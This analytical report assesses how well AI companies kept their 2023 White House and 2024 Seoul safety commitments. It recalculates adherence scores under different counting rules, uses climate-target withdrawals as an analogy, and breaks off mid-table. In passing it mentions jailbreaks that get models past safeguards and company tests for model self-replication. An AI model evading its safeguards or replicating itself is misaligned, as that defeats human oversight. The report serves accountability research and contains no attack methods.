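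These grades also measure safety practices against an absolute standard, rather than adherence to commitments. The indicators include scores on safety benchmarks and the military use of a company's models. For risk assessment, the experts are instructed to focus on what companies have implemented, "not stated commitments". A company that promised nothing and did nothing would get an F without having broken a promise. Anthropic's score of 2.66 out of a maximum of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that it kept 62 per cent of its commitments.

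### Withdrawn commitments

A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it, but the public will not get what the company promised. If scorers drop withdrawn promises from the calculation, a company that expects to break a promise can protect its rate of kept promises by withdrawing that promise first.

Corporate climate targets offer good evidence on how much this matters, because they have dates and numbers and there are many of them. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, a study in *Nature Climate Change*, looked at 1,041 companies that had set themselves targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own annual reports to CDP, a large database of climate disclosures, and sorted the companies into three groups:

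| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed, and reported the final result | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company last reported it as not yet achieved, then stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. The researchers excluded companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so the 320 were still answering the survey but no longer mentioned the target. They outnumbered the reported failures by more than three and a half to one. Finnair, the Finnish national airline, is one example. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its 2020 target was missing from its financial statements when 2020 arrived. The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero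 by 2045.

The success rate is 61 per cent if the scorer counts the 320 commitments as failures, and 88 per cent (633 ÷ 721) if the scorer drops them.

The true rate is probably somewhere in between. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the group includes both companies that quietly removed a target they were going to miss and companies that replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared did not cut their emissions significantly less than those that achieved theirs, but they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. Of those that had promised an absolute cut, whose results the researchers could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63.2 per cent would have missed the target. If the same share applied to all 320, about 118 would have succeeded, and the overall rate would be about 72 per cent. This estimate is rough because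 companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

Leaving out targets that disappeared can also distort comparisons between groups. Only two energy companies reported a failure, so a list of failures would make the sector look unusually reliable. But about 39 per cent of energy companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector.

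The study probably understates how many targets disappeared, because it classifies whole companies. A company that achieved one target and stopped mentioning another counts as having achieved its target. The researchers found media coverage of three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances, so a tracker based on press reports would have recorded three broken promises among 1,041 companies.

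There are far fewer AI developers than companies with climate targets, and journalists and campaigners watch them closely, so a withdrawn promise is less likely to go unnoticed. But AI developers have the same incentive to withdraw, and a conditional promise has no fixed date when outsiders would expect a result. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. If no model had reached the threshold by then, these pledges would count as neither kept nor broken in an adherence rate.

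Counting every withdrawal as a breach would be too strict, since it would penalize a company for replacing an outdated test with a better one. The Global Governance Program accepts that it may be wise not to comply with a commitment if conditions have changed dramatically or people have learned more about how to solve the problem. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they publish the change and the reasons.

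The register should record withdrawals in their own column, with the date, the company's reasons and whatever replaced the promise. A scorer should also note how soon the promise was due when the company withdrew it, because a company that drops a pause pledge weeks before it expects to reach the threshold deserves more suspicion than one that does so years ahead. A promise that the company withdrew only after missing the due date is still broken.

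For the invented company, eight of the ten commitments applied and fell due. It kept four, partly kept two and kept one late, and nobody knows whether the eighth, an insider-threat programme, exists. With half credit for the partly kept and late commitments, the company's adherence rate is 69 per cent if the programme does not exist and 81 per cent if it does. Its withdrawal rate, which should be reported alongside that range, is 11 per cent, or one of the nine commitments that applied to it.

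## How well were the 2023 White House commitments kept, category by category?

The 16 signatories of the White House list earned 256 of the 480 points that Wang and colleagues could have given them, or 53 per cent. Average scores for the eight commitments ran from 92 per cent for watermarking down to 23 per cent for the security of model weights. Indicators within a single commitment often differ even more:

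| Commitment | Average score | Indicator that most companies met | Indicator that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Marking images and video, among others (15 of 16) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reporting capabilities (16) | Reporting safety evaluations; reporting results of adversarial tests (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Advancing AI safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
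| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum on safety standards (16) | Sharing information with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Red-teaming by outsiders (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bug bounty (7) | Setting up a new bounty, contest or prize (4) |
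| Model-weight security | 23% | Securing the weights against unauthorised release (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

### What counted as evidence

Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. They collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks, product policies and model cards (short public descriptions of a model). They then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and they checked the resulting pages themselves. In all, they reviewed hundreds of documents. Two scorers each gave a source and a quotation for every score.

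The researchers judged flagship models, including OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Palantir and Scale AI generally don't build models, so the researchers looked at a product from each instead. Scale AI's was Donovan, a system for planning military and intelligence operations.

Some points are for things a company did before it made any commitments. Meta earned two of its 20 points for a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University on climate change and for a free course on deep learning, and the supporting pages for both date from 2022. Both actions meet the commitments, but the commitments can't have caused them.

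### Watermarking

To get all four points for watermarking, a company had to mark the audio and images its models produce, offer a tool that recognises them, and work with others on a common standard. The eight companies without audio or visual models got all four points by default.

The other eight companies still averaged 84 per cent, more than the 16 companies averaged on any other commitment. Google built SynthID, which watermarks and identifies AI-generated content, and Amazon says every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with a standard for noting where a picture or recording came from. The shared standard probably made this commitment easier to keep and document. Apple, which does not belong to the coalition, scored zero. It had said it intended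 to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the scorers found no evidence that it had.

Companies earned these points for having a marking system. The scorers did not test whether the marks survive editing or whether ordinary people can find them.

### Testing models and reporting the results

The red-teaming score was 35 per cent, although at least 12 of the 16 companies described some internal red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour. To earn the point, a company had to distinguish its own tests from those by outsiders and show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Seven companies did this, while Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce scored zero because they described tests without showing that they covered all these areas.

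For external red-teaming, the scorers looked for a structured exercise with outside experts and a description of what the experts did. Eight companies earned this point, but Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. Taking part in one event is weak evidence that a company kept a promise about "all major public releases". Stability AI's flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, came out the year after the event. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but did not earn the point, because it didn't explain how the testers worked.

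Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every risk on the White House list. Google had not documented tests of what happens when a model uses tools and interacts with other systems, Microsoft had not documented tests for self-replication, and Meta had documented neither. Anthropic's point looks a little generous because the published reason for it covers national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. However, Anthropic did report evaluations of autonomous replication elsewhere.

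A July 2024 article in Transformer, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* by Lynette Bye, supports two of the zeros. It noted that neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test whether a model could replicate itself. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company didn't test for this specifically, but said it assessed whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be a precursor.

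The same article also describes rushed testing, which the scores don't measure. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on its documents about o1. But according to a Washington Post report that Bye cites, OpenAI had rushed an earlier model, GPT-4o, through internal tests in one week. "We basically failed at the process", a whistleblower told the newspaper. Wang and colleagues scored whether a company had tested its flagship model and for which dangers, but not how long the tests took, and GPT-4o was not the flagship they assessed.

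The commitment on public reporting obliges companies to publish, so a missing document here is much closer to a broken promise. Companies had to report seven things about their flagship model. All 16 reported its capabilities, 15 its prohibited uses, 12 its limitations, and 12 its intended uses. Only seven discussed effects on society such as bias, five published evaluations for severe dangers, and five published the results of adversarial tests.

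Commercial interest probably explains much of this pattern. Customers want to know what a model can do, and a list of prohibited uses protects the company when somebody misuses its product. Test results about weapons or failed safeguards bring no such benefit and may embarrass the company. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all described how they attacked their models but not what they found. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia got no point for their published safety evaluations because none covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Only Anthropic earned all seven points. OpenAI missed two, for limitations and intended uses.

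Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, had dealt with the companies and was more satisfied. He said in September 2024 that they had "lived up to" a commitment to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system, and that these documents show the testing the companies have done (Miller 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Most signatories published such documents, but for most of them the scorers couldn't find the results about severe dangers that the White House text also asks for.

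### Protecting model weights and rewarding bug reports

Model-weight security has the lowest score, and public documents are an especially poor guide to it. The scorers accepted only measures that apply specifically to weights. Cohere says it limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, and Inflection restricts access to its data and code. Neither mentions weights, so neither got the point for access. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce provide clients with services for detecting insider threats, but don't clearly say they use them to protect their own AI systems. It would be surprising if none of the three did, so some companies probably scored zero for protections they have.

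Anthropic is the only company whose documents mention an insider-risk programme. The second company in the table is Palantir, which got all three security points by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it does not develop frontier models. Without those points, the average would be 17 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract. OpenAI and Microsoft earned two points each for secure environments and access controls. Meta said it intended to introduce insider-threat detection but gave no evidence that it had.

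The companies gave journalists a more favorable account of their progress. In autumn 2024, all the original signatories except Inflection sent details to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Miller reports that they said they were taking extra measures against insider threats. Even if all six were doing so, it could not have raised their scores, because Wang and colleagues did not use press reports.

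For bug bounties, a lack of public documentation is stronger evidence of a broken commitment, because a bounty can't attract the outsiders it pays to find and report flaws if they don't know about it. Wang and colleagues therefore found the average score of 34 per cent especially surprising. A company could earn one point for setting up a new bounty, contest or prize for flaws in its AI systems, and another for adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points, while Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta earned one. The other eight companies earned neither. The White House text joins the two options with "or", so every company that earned at least one point arguably kept the promise.

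Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the White House wording on bounties is very vague. He said that even a bounty "that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

The two reviews contradict each other on OpenAI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's bounty excluded all issues with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for expanding its bounty to include them. The OpenAI page that Wang and colleagues cite is from 2023, before the Transformer article, so a later change in the programme doesn't explain the disagreement. If Transformer is right, OpenAI's score of 100 per cent for third-party reporting is too high.

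### Sharing information

The average score for information sharing was 53 per cent, but the gap between its indicators was the widest on the list. Every company joined a forum on safety standards, while only two shared information with government.

A company earned points for sharing with other companies or with government only if it had a channel for non-public information whose main purpose was AI safety. Selling to the US government, as Palantir, Microsoft and Scale AI do, did not count. Neither did Cohere and Stability AI's participation in a Senate forum on AI, because the Senate had initiated the forum and it was not ongoing. OpenAI and Anthropic qualified through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

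The 16 companies earned a total of 34 points in this category, 30 of them for belonging to a group: 16 for the institute's consortium, 12 for the Frontier Model Forum and 2 for the AI Alliance, another industry group. Membership gives a company somewhere to send a warning about a dangerous capability, but it isn't evidence that the company has ever sent one.

Miller describes a more concrete case, though it comes from the company's own account. Anthropic says the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart.

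### Research and public benefit

The last two commitments are the vaguest, and their scores depend heavily on what the scorers chose to require. For research on societal risks, 12 companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, 11 for protecting children and 10 for advancing privacy. A company could earn the safety research point by publishing some papers or releasing a safety tool, so the point does not distinguish large research programmes from small ones.

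Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. A company had to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's can block malicious users. Microsoft has a responsible AI council and OpenAI a Safety and Security Committee, but neither company's documents showed an empowered trust and safety team. The figure of two out of 16 therefore partly reflects how companies name and organise their staff.

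Other evidence suggests that names alone don't explain the low score. David Evan Harris worked on civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Meta for five years, until 2023. In autumn 2024 he told a US Senate committee that "those teams do not exist" any more, according to Miller. His testimony is better evidence about Meta's conduct than a missing web page. But Miller doesn't say when the teams closed, and Meta may have closed one of them before it made the commitment in July 2023.

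The commitment on society's greatest challenges required projects for the public benefit. Nine companies passed, including IBM, which had pledged $30 million in technology and services for water management. Amazon got no point for helping customers develop drugs and save energy, because it sells those services commercially. The distinction between business and public benefit was not always clear, as Palantir passed for a partnership in which an energy company uses its software. Eight companies earned the point for training students and workers, usually through free courses or grants.

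No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The scorers wanted a lasting initiative that taught people about the nature, capabilities, limitations and impact of the technology. Microsoft had hosted a series about AI with the comedian Trevor Noah, but only once. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, and Meta had held a similar forum on chatbots. Both were consultations, which the scorers did not count as education. A few companies would have passed under a less demanding standard, but the result is still informative because a public education campaign would be hard for scorers to miss.

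### Differences between companies

OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) took the first six places. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Adding up the points by commitment shows where the two groups differ:

| Commitment | Six Forum members | Other ten companies |
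|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 88% |
| Information sharing | 83% | 35% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 43% |
| Third-party reporting | 75% | 10% |
| Red-teaming | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Model-weight security | 44% | 10% |

The gap is widest for third-party reporting, where the ten companies outside the Forum earned two of 20 possible points. For model-weight security they earned three of 30, all of which Palantir received by default. None of the ten documented any protection specific to its model weights.

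Forum membership itself explains little of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups. It earned each member two points for information sharing, and those two indicators account for only about five percentage points of the gap. The Forum has also published technical reports meant in part to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. A more important reason is probably that its members develop the powerful general-purpose models the list was written for and already publish long technical reports about them, while several of the other companies mainly sell software or services.

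The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months made the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. But the first group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, and Inflection scored only 37 per cent, below the September group's average. The scores therefore give little reason to think that signing early matters in itself.

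The eight companies that had published or otherwise discussed how their conduct related to the commitments (the six Forum members, Inflection and Salesforce) also scored higher, averaging 67 per cent against 40 per cent for the eight that had not. This may be because companies that take their promises seriously write more about them, or because writing more gives the scorers more to find, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

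### Earlier reviews

For the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each one. Every company except Inflection answered, and outside researchers commented, but she did not turn her findings into a rate. Wang and colleagues call this the most comprehensive analysis before their own. According to their summary, Heikkilä found evidence of technical measures, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

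Wang and colleagues' findings match Heikkilä's on watermarking but put the other commitments in a different order, although they write that the two largely agree. In their study, the seven companies Heikkilä surveyed scored 57 per cent for red-teaming, 71 per cent for third-party reporting, 75 per cent for information sharing and 76 per cent for public reporting. Red-teaming, where Heikkilä saw progress, thus scored lower than the three areas where she saw less. This is probably because the standards differed. A company can get credit in a survey for describing its red-teaming, while the scorers wanted proof that it covered every listed risk. They were more lenient on information sharing, where they accepted memberships as evidence.

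MIT Technology Review quoted Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, who saw some good practices but considered the companies "nowhere near" safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*). She was judging how well the companies govern AI, and a company could keep all eight commitments and still fall short of her standard.

Transformer called adherence "patchy" six days after Hindi's article appeared. Stein-Perlman told Bye that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often implementing them weakly. His description fits the Forum members' average of 74 per cent better than the overall average of 53 per cent, and the companies he discussed by name, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are all Forum members. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, saw "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through,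 and complained that outsiders don't know what companies test for or what they find. Bye discloses that her partner works at Google DeepMind.

The companies' answers to MLex that November suggest how much a score can depend on whether the scorer believes the company. All six that sent details told Miller that they ran both internal and external security tests on their latest systems before release. A month later, Wang and colleagues, scoring the documents they had collected, gave all six the point for internal red-teaming but only four the point for external red-teaming. The scorers recorded no relevant evidence for Amazon, although they noted under another indicator that it reported using external red-teaming without publishing the results. Microsoft had described building up its capacity for external tests but had not made clear whether outside experts had tested its models. The rate for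 external red-teaming among these six companies is 100 per cent by their own account and 67 per cent by the scorers' reading of their documents.

### No newer scores

The evidence behind all these figures is now almost two years old. Wang and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and revised it that September, and the conference version appeared in October, but the scores use only material published by 31 December 2024. Companies may since have published more, started new programmes or ended old ones. The indicators tied to a flagship model are the most likely to be out of date, because a company has to test and report on each new model. Nobody appears to have rescored the 16 companies on the White House list since.

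The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent but can't fill the gap. It grades safety practices in general, and at least four of its nine companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) never signed the 2023 list. Its evidence also differs, because the institute supplemented public documents with a survey in which companies could report information they had not published. All but those four companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

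## How far do the White House scores depend on counting choices?

The average score of 53 per cent comes from 480 decisions to give a company a point or withhold it, and from a few rules for adding the points up. Other rules produce very different averages from the same documents:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule: every indicator is worth one point | 256 ÷ 480 | 53% |
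| Leave out watermarking for companies without audio or image models | 224 ÷ 448 | 50% |
| Give the eight commitments equal weight | average of the eight rates | 49% |
| Count only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 134 ÷ 180 | 74% |
| Give half a point where the scorers found related but insufficient evidence | 315 ÷ 480 | 66% |
| Count a commitment as kept only if the company earned all its points | 24 ÷ 128 | 19% |
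| Count a commitment as kept if the company earned at least one of its points | 98 ÷ 128 | 77% |

The published average, the equal-weight average and the Forum members' average also appear in the paper by Wang and colleagues. The other rates, and any figures below not attributed to the paper, are recalculated from its indicator table and appendix.

Dropping the watermarking points that did not apply or changing the weights moves the average by only three or four percentage points. The average depends far more on how much a company has to do or document before it gets credit.

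### What a zero means

A zero means only that the scorers found no sufficient document, so 53 per cent is roughly the minimum rate of fulfilment. The minimum is rough because the scorers awarded some points generously and gave others to companies whose products the commitment did not cover. The remaining 47 per cent is certainly not a breach rate, because only 40 of the 224 zeros concern public reporting, the one commitment that obliges companies to publish. Even some of those 40 may not be breaches, since under the White House text companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

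The appendix gives a reason for every score, and the reasons for the zeros differ a good deal. In about 105 cases the scorers found nothing relevant. In about 120 cases they found something related to the promise but judged it insufficient. (A few entries could go either way, and the appendix has one more zero than the table.) The mix depends on the type of commitment:

| Commitment | Zeros | Zeros where the scorers found something related |
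|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 31 | 25 |
| Red-teaming | 31 | 21 |
| Third-party reporting | 21 | 11 |
| Research on societal risks | 29 | 15 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 31 | 15 |
| Public reporting | 40 | 19 |
| Model-weight security | 37 | 13 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 5 | 1 |

The low scores for red-teaming and for model-weight security therefore have different explanations. Most companies that missed a red-teaming point had described some testing, but not in enough detail or not for all the required risks. A less demanding scorer would have given many of them the point. Most of the zeros on model-weight security went to companies that had published nothing on the subject, so changing the standard of proof would not raise their scores.

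A company's score can depend on a few sentences of disclosure. Anthropic and Cohere both ran bug bounty programmes open only to invited researchers. Anthropic got the point for establishing a bounty, but Cohere did not because its disclosure policy had too little detail for the scorers to judge what the programme did.

Giving half a point for each of the 120 or so cases with related evidence would raise the overall rate to 66 per cent. Half a point is too generous for some of them. Scale AI, for example, had offered prizes in a project called Humanity's Last Exam, but the project did not ask anyone to report unsafe behaviour in Scale AI's own systems. Half a point would reward the company for something it had not promised. The 66 per cent is still a useful indication of how much of the shortfall comes from the scorers' threshold.

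### What membership of a forum proves

The information-sharing score depends especially heavily on what a scorer accepts as evidence. Companies earned 34 of the 64 points in this category. Sixteen of these are for joining a forum on safety standards. The companies had promised to do exactly that, so membership is good evidence.

Companies earned another 14 points through membership of two organisations, with no evidence required that they had shared any information themselves. Eight companies earned the point for sharing information with other companies because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum or the AI Alliance. The six Forum members also earned the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without these 14 points, the category's score falls to 20 ÷ 64, or 31 per cent.

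A more trusting scorer could accept membership of the US government's AI safety consortium as evidence for every indicator it might support. That would add 23 points and raise the score to 57 out of 64, or 89 per cent.

The highest and lowest figures describe the same companies on the same date. The 31 per cent is closer to the evidence on how much information was actually shared, though most of it still comes from points for joining a group.

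### Commitments that did not apply

Eight companies passed on watermarking only because they have no audio or image models. Leaving out their 32 passes lowers the watermarking score from 59 out of 64 (92 per cent) to 27 out of 32 (84 per cent), and the overall average from 256 out of 480 (53 per cent) to 224 out of 448 (50 per cent).

Wang and colleagues report an average of 83.9 per cent for the companies that had such models, but 27 ÷ 32 is 84.4 per cent. The gap appears to come from Amazon, which received the point for marking audio although its Nova models did not produce audio. Leaving that point out gives 26 ÷ 31, which is 83.9 per cent.

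Palantir's three default points for model-weight security have a large effect, since all 16 companies together earned only 11 in the category. There are three ways to treat them:

- Count them as passes: 11 ÷ 48, or 23 per cent.
- Count them as failures: 8 ÷ 48, or 17 per cent.
- Leave them out: 8 ÷ 45, or 18 per cent.

Leaving them out makes the most sense, because a company can't protect model weights it doesn't have. But the same reasoning might apply to Scale AI, which also generally doesn't build models. The scorers gave Scale AI three zeros for model-weight security, explaining that they had found no relevant evidence. Leaving out both companies gives 8 ÷ 42, or 19 per cent.

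One indicator measures whether a company extended its existing bug bounty programme to AI systems. Inflection had no programme to extend and scored zero.

There are 36 default points in all: 32 for watermarking, one for Amazon's audio and three for Palantir's model weights. 

Without them, the overall average is 220 ÷ 444, which still rounds to 50 per cent.

The effect on individual companies is larger. Half of Palantir's 14 points were defaults, and without them its score falls from 47 to 30 per cent (7 ÷ 23). Inflection's falls from 37 to 27 per cent (7 ÷ 26) without its watermarking points. Most of the default points went to companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, so the published scores understate the gap between Forum members and the other ten companies. Without the defaults, the members average 74 per cent (129 ÷ 175) and the others 34 per cent (91 ÷ 269), which widens the gap from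 34 to 40 percentage points.

### Differences between versions of the paper

The average differs between versions of the paper by Wang and colleagues. It is 53 per cent in the preprint's abstract, 54 per cent in the abstract of the published conference paper, and 52 per cent on both the conference's web page and the listing at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The body of the paper has 53.3 per cent, which matches the 256 points in the indicator table.

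Two inconsistencies in the paper may explain the lower figure. The table gives Palantir full marks for model-weight security, but the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. That discrepancy is also why the abstract has 17 per cent for that commitment and the results section has 22.9 per cent. Scale AI has a point in the table for sharing information with other companies, but a zero for the same indicator in the appendix. The appendix looks right, because it explains that Scale AI's partnerships were commercial and were not mainly for safety.

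The company scores listed in the text match the lower count in both cases. They add up to 252 points, or 52.5 per cent, which can round to either 52 or 53. No figures in the table produce 54 per cent, which would take at least 257 points.

These differences matter little for the overall average but more for model-weight security, where the figure is 23 per cent on one page and 17 per cent on another. The gap comes from an inconsistency about one company, but a reader could mistake it for a change in what the industry did.

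### Weights and units

With equal weights for the eight commitments, the average is 49 per cent, or 47 per cent without the default points.

Equal weights also change some companies' ranks. Microsoft moves from fourth place to third, with 74 per cent against Google's 72, because it earned full marks for third-party reporting and that small category now counts for more. OpenAI and Anthropic stay first and second, and Apple stays last.

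Counting whole commitments instead of indicators makes a much bigger difference. Sixteen companies with eight commitments each make 128 pairs. A company earned every available point in only 24 of these pairs, or 19 per cent, and nine of the 24 were default passes. Without those nine, the figure is 15 of 119, or 13 per cent. But a company earned at least one point in 98 of the 128 pairs, or 77 per cent. Critics could therefore report that the companies fully kept about one commitment in eight, while defenders could use the same scores to report that they acted on about three quarters.

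The stricter rule lowers the rate most for commitments with many parts. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points for public reporting, so the rate for that commitment would fall from 64 per cent to 6 per cent.

The published score treats the bounty commitment's two indicators as separate duties, but the White House text offers them as alternatives. If either is enough, the rate rises from 34 to 50 per cent, and to 100 per cent among the Forum members. This reading follows the text more closely, but it does not measure how good the bounties were.

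### Which companies and models count

Counting only the six Forum members roughly doubles the rates for third-party reporting (to 9/12), red-teaming (to 12/18) and model-weight security (to 8/18), though model-weight security is still the lowest category. These figures are more relevant than the averages for all 16 companies to readers who care mainly about frontier model developers.

Leaving out one or two companies changes the overall average less. Without Apple, which signed a year after the first group, it is 252 ÷ 450, or 56 per cent. Without Palantir and Scale AI, it is 230 ÷ 420, or 55 per cent.

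The scores also depend on which model's documents are counted. The scorers assessed one flagship model or system for each company, but some of their evidence concerns other products. Google's flagship was Gemini, but the documents cited for its intended and prohibited uses cover Gemma, a separate family of models. For Salesforce, the scorers assessed XGen but awarded the same two points based on model cards for Einstein. Removing these four points would lower the public reporting score from 64 to 61 per cent and leave it in second place.

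### How often the scorers agreed

Wang and colleagues call the two scorers' initial agreement of 75.6 per cent substantial. But with only two possible marks, two people who tossed coins would agree about half the time. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

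A kappa of 0 means that the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. Calculating it requires the share of points that each scorer awarded at first, which the paper does not give. If both awarded points at the final rate of 53.3 per cent, they would both give a point by chance in 0.533 × 0.533, or 28.4 per cent, of cases. They would both give a zero in 0.467 × 0.467, or 21.8 per cent. Chance agreement would then be 50.2 per cent:

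kappa = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. People who use kappa often call a value in this range "moderate" and one above 0.6 "substantial". The result does not depend much on the assumed rate of awarding points. If each scorer had awarded points in 40 per cent of cases, kappa would be 0.49, and at 70 per cent it would be 0.42.

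The scorers disagreed on 117 pairs, which the whole team settled by discussion. Under the same assumption, both scorers had independently awarded about 198 points. The overall score would have been 41 per cent if the team had resolved every disagreement against the company, and 66 per cent if it had resolved every one in the company's favour. The team was unlikely to do either, but a second team working from the same documents could easily arrive at an average several points away from 53 per cent.

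### Which rankings survive

The next table compares the eight commitments under five rules. Only the first and third columns include the default points. The fourth gives half a point for related but insufficient evidence, and the fifth counts a commitment as kept only if the company earned every applicable point.

| Commitment | Published | Defaults left out | Forum members | Half credit | Every part kept |
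|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 84% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 64% | 81% | 73% | 6% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 55% | 75% | 66% | 6% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 53% | 83% | 71% | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 35% | 67% | 57% | 13% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 35% | 50% | 51% | 0% |
| Third-party reporting | 34% | 34% | 75% | 52% | 19% |
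| Model-weight security | 23% | 18% | 44% | 32% | 0% |

Watermarking ranks first in every column. It would lose first place only if another category were scored unusually leniently, for example by accepting consortium membership as proof of information sharing. Model-weight security ranks last in every column, though it ties with society's greatest challenges in the fifth. Among the Forum members, information sharing would fall to 33 per cent, below model-weight security, if membership did not count as proof.

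The gap between watermarking and model-weight security is also too wide for scorer disagreement to explain. With the default points left out, the gap is 66 percentage points. If the 117 disputed pairs were spread evenly across the commitments, reversing all of them to narrow the gap would reduce it by at most about 49 points.

The order in the middle is much less certain. In the published table, research on societal risks is one point ahead of information sharing, 35 to 34 out of 64. Red-teaming and society's greatest challenges are tied at 17 out of 48, and one more point for third-party reporting would put it ahead of both. These scores aren't enough to conclude that companies take red-teaming more seriously than third-party reporting, or the reverse.

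Public reporting scores higher than red-teaming in every column except the last, but its lead comes from the things that are easier to report. Companies earned 55 of 64 points, or 86 per cent, for reporting capabilities, limitations, and intended and prohibited uses. They earned 17 of 48, or 35 per cent, for reporting safety evaluations, effects on society and the results of adversarial tests, the same percentage as for red-teaming.

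## How many companies did what they promised at Seoul in 2024?

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Because they promised to publish, a signatory without a public framework has probably broken its commitment. A missing document was much weaker evidence of a broken promise for most of the White House commitments.

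Of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, ten have published a safety framework. Nine or ten met the deadline, depending on whether a draft counts. About six published a framework with all the main parts they had promised, although scorers disagree about which six.

### Who has published a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. The table below adds the eight signatories missing from METR's list. It also includes newer versions of the frameworks, mostly from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and some publication years from the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

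| Company | Signed | Published? | Latest known version or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | Yes | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Yes | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | Yes | Frontier AI Safety Framework, 2025 |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
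| IBM | May 2024 | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Inflection | May 2024 | No | December 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
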